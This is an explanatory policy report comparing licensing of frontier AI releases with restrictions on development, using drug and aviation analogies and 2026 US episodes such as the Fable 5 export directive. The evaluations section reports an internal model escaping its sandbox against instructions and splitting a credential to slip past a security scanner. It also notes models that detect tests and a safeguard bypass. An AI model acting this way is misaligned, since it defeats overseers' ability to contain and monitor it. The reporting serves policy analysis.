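# Licensing the release of frontier AI compared with restricting its development

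## Releasing a model and developing one: two points at which to regulate

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. To prevent serious harm from them, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, a government can intervene when a company wants to release a finished model, or earlier, while the company is still building it. A release licence is government approval that a developer must obtain before making a model available outside the company. A development restriction is a rule that limits, sets conditions on or stops the training of a model, or the research and computing power behind it. One kind is training approval, which requires a developer to get permission before starting or continuing a large training run.

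A country can both license the release of models and restrict their development, but the two policies fail in different ways. A release licence does not cover a model that its developer never releases, while a development restriction depends on the government's ability to find and stop work inside companies and data centres.

Licensing entered mainstream AI policy in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models that year. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, lists other supporters, including the head of the research organisation RAND and the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Also in 2023, an open letter called for a pause in the training of the most powerful models.

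### The stages of a model's life

Before training a model, a developer decides how large it will be, collects and cleans training data, and secures a cluster of specialised chips, often by renting them from a cloud company. At this point it can already estimate the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training will take. (FLOPS, or operations per second, measures a computer's speed.) The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, is among the most advanced. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold.

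Training comes next. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. The weights start out random. During pre-training, the developer's computers run the network over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding the answers the developer wants. Training produces the final weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

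Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) recommended testing for dangerous abilities both during training, on saved copies of the partly trained model, and immediately afterwards. Such tests are an imperfect guide. AAP's announcement of Bengio's review, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, notes that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

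Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including for testing and research, whether or not anyone outside ever gets access. It often starts long before the public hears of the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic began using an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Some companies now require their own checks at this stage. OpenAI, for example, introduced a compulsory evaluation of its Astra model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) before wider use by staff.

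Many models then go to a limited group. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among a developer's options. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests to them.

Release here means making a model available outside its developer, through an online service or by publishing its weights. Giving access to a limited group is a narrow form of release. The form matters because a developer can shut down an online service but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Policy documents often use the term "deployment" instead, which can also cover internal use.

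Finally, developers keep fine-tuning models (training them further on selected material) after release, and anyone who has a model's published weights can do the same. A licence for one version therefore needs a rule on how much change requires a new licence. Under the European guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

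Developing a model and putting it to use overlap in practice. Anderljung and colleagues observe that developers often have paid testers try models and use them in-house well before wide release.

### Where each policy acts

| Stage | Release licence | Development restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No direct effect | The developer may have to notify the government, argue that the run is safe, or obtain approval |
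| Training | Acts only through conditions attached to a later licence | The government can cap training compute or stop a run |
| Testing | Supplies evidence for the decision on release | Supplies evidence for continuing or stopping |
| Internal use | The developer needs no approval | Covers use in AI research, and otherwise works by preventing or delaying the model itself |
| Limited access | Depends on whether the law counts small groups | No direct effect |
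| Public release | The developer needs approval | No direct effect |
| Later modification | Large changes may need new approval | Covers large new training runs |

A release licence can influence how a model is developed, to some extent. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a system in which developers need a licence only to release a model, but receive it only if they trained the model safely and securely. Regulators would enforce such conditions by threatening to refuse the licence, which would matter little to a company that plans to keep the model to itself. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that some developers would do this, using a model to create intellectual property and selling that instead.

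Development restrictions range from mild to severe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before training, and eventually need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The assessment could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Anderljung and colleagues also point to American rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens, which apply to research long before a product exists.

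A government can regulate at more than one point. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need another to train a model there and would apply again before offering the model to customers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise treat approval as something a government can require before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights or opens an online service.

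### Five routes to harm

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can endanger the public. The common assumption that a model is harmless until its release comes from ordinary products. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys take place before sale because the main danger is to the buyer, and a car that never leaves the factory endangers few people. METR still regards testing AI models before release as probably necessary, but objects to treating an unreleased model as safe.

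Harm can arrive by at least five routes.

1. **The approved release itself.** A regulator can approve a model whose dangers the tests missed, or users can find a way around its safeguards. This is the route a release licence addresses most directly. METR accepts that testing at this stage can prevent many harms, including criminal use of online services and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons.

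2. **Use or accident inside the developer.** An employee may misuse a model, or the model may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs. Harm of this kind has already occurred: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes a 2026 intrusion into another company's platform mainly to a research model that was for internal use only.

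3. **Theft or unauthorised access.** Intruders or disloyal staff can copy the weights or get into a system that runs the model. METR points out that training is harder to undo than release in this respect. Closing an online service ends misuse through that service, but the weights remain on a disk for someone to steal. The danger does not belong to unreleased models alone, since Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one.

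4. **Copying of abilities.** Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The method needs an existing model to learn from, so it spreads abilities without directly advancing the frontier. A release licence can delay the moment when outsiders get outputs to copy. It does not bind the copy.

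5. **Release by someone outside the licensing state.** A foreign company can publish the weights of its own model, and people everywhere can download them. A national release licence has no hold over that company. Neither has a national development restriction, unless the state controls the chips the company needs or has reached an agreement with its government.

Existing law covers only part of this list. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper examined the European rules, new laws in California and New York, and a bill in the US Congress. They attributed the gaps to an assumption inherited from product regulation that risk begins when outsiders start using the product. The two state laws require reports about internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The congressional bill provided for enforcement only against systems released externally.

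### Reach and enforcement

The two policies can be compared by the share of risk each removes. This equals the share of risk the policy covers multiplied by how often it works in the cases it covers. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that half of the risk comes through releases that a licence would cover, and that the licensing body prevents 70% of that risk. The licence then removes 35% of the total (0.5 × 0.7). Suppose also that a development restriction covers 90% of the risk, because it acts before most routes to harm exist. If the restriction works 60% of the time, it removes 54% of the total, much more than the licence. If companies evade it so often that it works only 30% of the time, it removes 27%, and the licence is the better policy. The two remove the same amount of risk when the restriction works about 39% of the time (0.35 ÷ 0.9).

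That break-even point moves with the assumption about reach:

| Share of risk a release licence reaches | Risk removed if it catches 70% | How often a restriction reaching 90% must work to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | about 16% |
| 50% | 35% | about 39% |
| 80% | 56% | about 62% |

People who believe that theft and internal accidents make up most of the danger will accept even an unreliable development restriction, while those who worry mainly about criminals using public services will want strong proof that it can work. The assumed 90% is also high for a country acting alone. If foreign developers account for so much of the risk that a national restriction reaches only 60% of it, a restriction that works 60% of the time removes 36% of the risk, almost exactly as much as the licence does.

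Supporters of restricting development argue that it has wider reach, while supporters of licensing release argue that it is easier to enforce, largely because releases are visible. Any regulator can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and competitors' complaints. Kwon and Casper find that internal systems produce no such signals and that regulators depend on what companies choose to disclose.

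The main reply is that large training runs are hard to do without many chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as particularly sensitive to policies on computing power for this reason, but it also describes how such policies are becoming less effective. Developers can now spread training over several data centres and acquire some abilities cheaply through distillation. Recent gains have also come partly from letting models work longer on each problem after training, which a limit on training compute would not cover.

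In theory, using both policies reduces risk more than using either alone. Combining the licence with the weak restriction, which works 30% of the time, would remove about 52% of the risk, compared with 27% for the restriction alone and 35% for the licence alone. This estimate assumes that the restriction covers everything the licence covers and that the two policies fail independently. The second assumption is doubtful, since a government with too few experts to oversee training may well have too few to judge releases.

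The sum leaves out the benefits that a rule prevents, such as the use of a model by doctors, scientists and the people who defend computer networks. It also leaves out the risks that a rule creates. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that holding back release while development continues can make matters worse, because companies keep using their best models to build better ones. The gap between internal and public models then widens, outsiders have less chance to notice problems or prepare, and power becomes more concentrated. If a licence raised the other half of the risk in the example by a fifth, that would add 10 percentage points and reduce the licence's net benefit from 35% to 25%.

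The essay offers reasoning but no measurements. It concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that it denies rival companies a tool for speeding up their own AI research. It recommends against delaying release without also slowing development and internal use.

Development restrictions also have side effects. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn that badly aimed rules could burden research on making AI reliable and safe, which regulators want more of. Smith adds that complicated requirements could entrench a handful of powerful companies, which can afford the paperwork more easily than smaller rivals.

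## Drug approval as the model for licensing AI releases

People who propose licences for AI models usually point to drug approval. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation", in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

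Under this definition, licensing means that a regulator can refuse a release because of test results, and many rules require testing without providing that power. A 2023 US executive order on AI, for instance, required developers to report certain test results but did not make release depend on them.

### How a medicine reaches the market

Congress built the drug system in stages, often after disasters. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but only once they were on the market. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common strep-throat drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects,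 mainly outside the US, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

Today's rules are in the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section. In outline, a new drug goes through six steps:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It sends the FDA these results and a plan for human trials. The trials may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects.
3. It runs the trials, first checking for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and then measuring safety and effectiveness in patients.
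4. It applies for approval, submitting full reports of the trials, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label.
5. The FDA has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. A company that gets a refusal can appeal to a federal court.
6. After approval, the FDA can withdraw the drug if new evidence shows that it is unsafe. If there is an imminent danger to public health, the head of the department can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

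The company bears the burden of proof. The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests do not show that it is safe, even if no evidence shows that it is dangerous. The FDA must also weigh benefits against risks, which is why it can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects.

Step 2 means that the FDA controls part of a drug's development as well as its sale. It can stop a trial at any time with an order called a clinical hold. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the reasons include an unreasonable risk to volunteers, unqualified investigators and too little information to judge the danger. During a hold, nobody new may join the trial, and patients already taking the drug normally have to stop.

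A drug company needs permission before it gives the first dose to a volunteer, because that is when the drug first puts people at risk. Much of the disagreement about AI licensing is over when an AI system first does so, which could be at release, at first internal use or during the training run itself.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation changes how companies behave long before the regulator makes a decision. The regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so companies test more. Patents also make the newest drugs the most profitable, so even a successful company depends on future approvals and has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

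Companies have less incentive to study a drug once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

### The 2023 licensing proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate committee that a US or global agency license the most powerful AI systems and have the power to take licences away, according to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress, calls for new agency*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules* described licences for creating large models and tests that models would have to pass before release, so the proposal covered development as well as release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, asked Congress the same year for an FDA-like review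 of AI systems before large-scale use.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, developed the comparison with medicine. A developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and would keep it only by continuing to meet safety standards. Besides granting or refusing a licence, a regulator could allow release with extra safeguards. If someone discovered a new ability after release, the developer would have to repeat the risk assessment. A separate licence for development could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each large training run.

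Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They thought licences made sense only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They also cited American polls in which 52% and 70% of respondents supported government approval of some AI systems.

The drug system maps onto AI roughly as follows:

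| Medicine | Frontier AI model | Weak point in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Evaluations during training | Thieves can already copy the partly trained weights |
| Permission for human trials | Training approval, or permission for internal use | A release licence alone has no such step |
| Human trials | Evaluations and access for a limited group | Experts have no agreed list of harms to measure |
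| Approval | Release licence | Nobody has settled how safe is safe enough |
| Label | Conditions on who may use the model and with what safeguards | Users find ways around safeguards |
| Withdrawal | Closing the online service | Nobody can recall published weights |

### Where AI departs from medicine

Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Ezell examined what makes drug approval workable. The regulator knows which molecule it is assessing and which companies make it. Doctors know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to measure how often they occur. Companies can't easily hide a trial or an illegal sale, because hospitals, insurers and prescribing doctors are involved. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

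The product is harder to define for AI than for drugs. A molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers keep changing AI models, for instance by fine-tuning them or connecting them to software tools. Regulators would have to decide when a changed model needs a new licence. The changes also make evidence harder to collect. Doctors can pool evidence from thousands of patients who take the same drug, but an incident involving one version of a model may be weak evidence about another.

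The harms of AI are also much less familiar than those of drugs. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. They think AI may be harder still, because nobody has imagined some of the possible harms. Testers tend to look for dangers they can picture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

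The risks of AI can also spread beyond its users. A medicine mainly endangers the people who take it, so a trial can count side effects among its volunteers. But a criminal can use an AI model to attack the computers of a hospital that has never used the model, and a trial of volunteers can't count that kind of harm. Because such risks also cross borders, Carpenter and Ezell consider aligning countries' rules far more important for AI than for drugs.

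Finally, an AI model may cause harm before it is approved. Unlike a failed drug, which few people would want to steal, an unreleased model is worth stealing. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should also cover large training runs, some later modifications and the operation of large data centres.

Enforcement would require a large staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators receive hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter. AI developers face no comparable oversight. But large training runs need a lot of computing power, so cloud companies may notice unreported runs.

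Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but they do not rule it out. They suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and using the experience to improve tests and definitions. The FDA's powers grew this way between 1906 and 1962. Europe once had laxer drug standards than the United States but later tightened them, which shows that countries do not always compete by weakening their rules.

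They acknowledge a serious weakness in their plan. Learning from incidents works when the incidents are survivable and the damage can be repaired. If the first major AI accident is catastrophic, gradual regulation will have started too late. AI regulators are also unlikely to have the decades that drug regulators had to learn.

### A certification process that begins before training

*Certified Safe* proposes an additional, earlier permission to address harm that could occur before an AI model is approved. The proposal is based mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of new aircraft, which includes testing prototypes before passengers board. It covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and would be run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

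During planning, a developer tells the agency how much training compute it expects to use. If the figure is above the threshold, the developer applies for permission to train. The application describes the model, its training data, the training schedule, and safety and security measures. It also includes predictions of how well the model will perform at several points during training.

The agency can check these predictions. A developer that overestimates its model's abilities has to pay for unnecessary precautions, while one that underestimates them risks a pause or closer scrutiny, so developers benefit from learning to forecast accurately.

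While the model trains, the developer and the agency agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to check each one. The developer runs the experiments after training, and the agency verifies the results. If the model meets the requirements, the agency issues a document setting out how the developer may release it and which safeguards must stay in place. The agency can later order a recall, much as the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024.

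The plan lists several of its own difficulties. A company could secretly use a model in-house without permission. Regulators do not yet know how to write a complete list of requirements, or how to design experiments that prove a model meets each one. The compute threshold may also miss dangerous models as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion weights was outperforming the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a widely used test of general knowledge.

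*Certified Safe* allows for a system that at first requires approval only before release, and later adds approval for training as models become more attractive to thieves. This order would be easier to introduce, but regulators would have no equivalent of the clinical hold in the early years, when they have the least experience.

### What evaluations can miss

Every version of approval regulation depends on tests to reveal danger before release, but tests can miss it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on hard problems for very long periods. The company's evaluations had not detected several kinds of unwanted behaviour, which appeared only when a limited group of staff used the model.

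In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Under the contest rules, entrants were to submit their work on the public site GitHub, and the model followed the rules instead of its instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems) and then posted its work. Earlier models had stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them.

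In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

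OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt the sequence. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

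OpenAI still calls evaluations before deployment "essential", but argues that no fixed set of them can anticipate every behaviour. The case supports that view, though the replay was small and the company was judging its own product. It also shows why the drug comparison needs its second step, since limited use by staff worked as a trial and produced evidence that the earlier tests had not. But the trial was risky, because the model got out of its sandbox, and a release licence would not have required OpenAI to get permission before starting it.

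Bengio's review notes that some models can recognise tests, which makes the problem worse because a good result is weaker evidence when the model has detected the test. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach models to behave well only under test. Drug trials have no real parallel, because a molecule does not react to being in a trial.

Imperfect tests can still be worth having. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that the tests wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. The figures are illustrative:

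| Share of dangerous models the tests catch | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models held back | Share of approved models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 9 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 5.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 9 | 9.0% |

Without tests, 10% of released models would be dangerous. Good tests cut that share by about three quarters. Poor tests barely change it, and they hold back more than four safe models for each dangerous one they stop. They may also do harm if customers take approval as a guarantee of safety.

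The table leaves out how licensing affects developers. If approval depends on evidence, companies have a reason to produce better evidence and to fix problems before they apply. This incentive may be the best argument for licensing while tests are still weak, but it works only if the regulator can recognise good evidence. Otherwise, companies will learn to pass the test without making the model safer.

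The drug standard would be hard to apply literally. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which advanced AI systems would have to be "proven safe" before release, as medicines are. With today's evaluations, a regulator that enforced this requirement might have to refuse every frontier model. A workable licence would need a lower standard, such as evidence that particular dangers are small and that safeguards against them withstand attack.

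### Whether to make vetting compulsory

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, responded to Hassett's remarks in May 2026. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* accepts that frontier models raise real cybersecurity concerns but rejects the comparison with drugs. Castro argues that AI models are information products, closer to software or publishing. American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards and does not require permission in advance.

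The comparison with speech makes more sense for a chatbot that answers questions than for a system that takes actions. OpenAI's model evaded a security scanner, which by any ordinary standard is conduct rather than speech.

Castro's argument about delay is harder to answer. The FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers often release new AI models within months. Even the FDA's 180 days could be long enough for a rival to release something better. *Certified Safe* proposes shortening the wait by settling the requirements during the model's training, but the regulator would then need enough experts to follow every large project from the start.

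Castro also argues that licensing would burden American companies without stopping foreign ones from publishing their models. National restrictions on development share this weakness. Castro would rather spend money on fixing insecure software and on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, mostly under voluntary arrangements with developers.

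The think tank Third Way made the opposite case in August. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposes requiring every frontier model to pass a review before release in the United States. Sexton argues that companies can leave a voluntary system at any time and that CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small for systematic testing. Sexton would raise the budget to at least $100 million a year. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first, and decisions to block a model would expire after a set time and be reversible where possible.

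Castro and Sexton both fear political interference but disagree about whether licensing would make it worse. Castro expects officials to use a licensing power to reward and punish companies. Sexton replies that the government already has a veto in practice, as it showed in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. A law with published criteria, Sexton argues, would make that power more predictable. A statute that sets deadlines, requires officials to give reasons and allows appeals, as the drug law does, would limit officials more than improvised orders do, but a vague statute would give them more power to favor or punish companies.

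Sexton admits that putting the decision in a government department leaves room for White House pressure. Private auditors licensed by the government could do the reviews instead, perhaps faster and with more independence from politicians. But they would find it harder to get classified information, and they might go easy on the companies that pay them.

Sexton asks for safety evaluations throughout development, but the proposed block applies only to release. A developer whose model failed the review could keep using it in-house.

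### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose closing that gap by regulating the companies that build frontier models. In their example, the rules would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The rules could cover everything the company does with its models, including internal use, as well as its defences against spies and disloyal staff.

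Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A failure in a bank's procedures, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI developer keeps running and changing its models after release, and one compromised model could undermine others that it helps to build or monitor.

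Their approach also avoids having to define a new model. They argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger now that models also gain ability by working longer on each problem. A small version of o1, a model of this kind that OpenAI released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. It is also unclear how to measure training compute, including whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

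If a rule applied only to developers who found dangerous abilities in their models, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities. A licence that requires tests from every large developer avoids this problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the companies would have to do. Their duties could range from publishing information about risks to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear power plants do. Company-based regulation can therefore be used to license releases, restrict development or do neither. It determines which companies the rules cover, but a regulator would still have to judge whether a particular model or training run was safe enough.

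A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail, because courts and regulators can already treat connected companies as one, and only a handful of firms work at the frontier. But the threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and they admit they have no very good answer for dangerous abilities spreading to developers behind the frontier.

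## United States control of model releases in 2026

No US law requires companies to get approval before releasing an AI model, but in the summer of 2026 the government decided who could use the most capable American models, and when. It forced Anthropic to shut down two models three days after their release, and OpenAI held back another at the government's request. The government acted through a voluntary programme, an export rule and private talks.

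### From a voluntary programme to a shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for developers to submit their models voluntarily for inspection. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other selected partners, whom they would choose together with officials. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

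The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The disclaimer applies to training approval as well as release licences, but it does not limit officials' powers under other laws.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence.

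At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

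A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, triggered the directive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, objected that the bypass was narrow and that officials had described it only verbally.

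Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including some much weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against it.

### How an export rule reached an AI service

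Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, tells a particular company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to write a general rule first.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that worry, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

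The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The control therefore restricted part of the company's internal use, which an ordinary release licence would not have done. The restriction depended on nationality rather than danger, so an American engineer could lawfully keep using Fable 5 for research while a foreign colleague on the same project could not.

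Lawyers disagree about whether someone who queries a model receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer never sees the model's weights or source code. Three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress has also been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

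Commerce could reply that access to a model lets foreign laboratories distill it. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument by pointing to the rules for ordinary software, which let a company give a foreign national in the United States a program in machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

The government's case is stronger for employees who handle the weights directly, because the weights are the technology. The part of the order that applied within the company may therefore have had the strongest legal basis, and the part that removed a public product the weakest.

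On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the control lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order, while Anthropic complied with it and negotiated.

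### The return of Fable 5

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for that model. The control on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed in place for another four days, so Anthropic's foreign employees still needed a licence to use it.

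The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic had added a classifier trained to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, not Fable 5's resistance to attacks in general.

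Even a 1% failure rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). But real attempts are not independent. Anthropic also monitors for misuse, and it expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker.

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment covers the old safeguards, CAISI thought highly of protections that the head of its own department had treated as inadequate.

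The repair, a new classifier, blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable 5 to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a slightly successful attack would reach only low-risk material. A regulator that demands a fix for every minor bypass will push developers to block even more harmless requests, which will hinder programmers who repair insecure software.

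Officials and companies had no shared standard for deciding when a bypass justifies a recall. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's own tests, the June bypass would score very low on added ability. A regulator could use this scale but would need to check the scores that companies give themselves.

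### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with about 20 companies and told officials who they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", in an announcement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Google also let officials examine a cybersecurity model before releasing it that month, Fortune (2026) reported.

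The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official explaining that the government does not have to "broadcast" a document just because it is unclassified.

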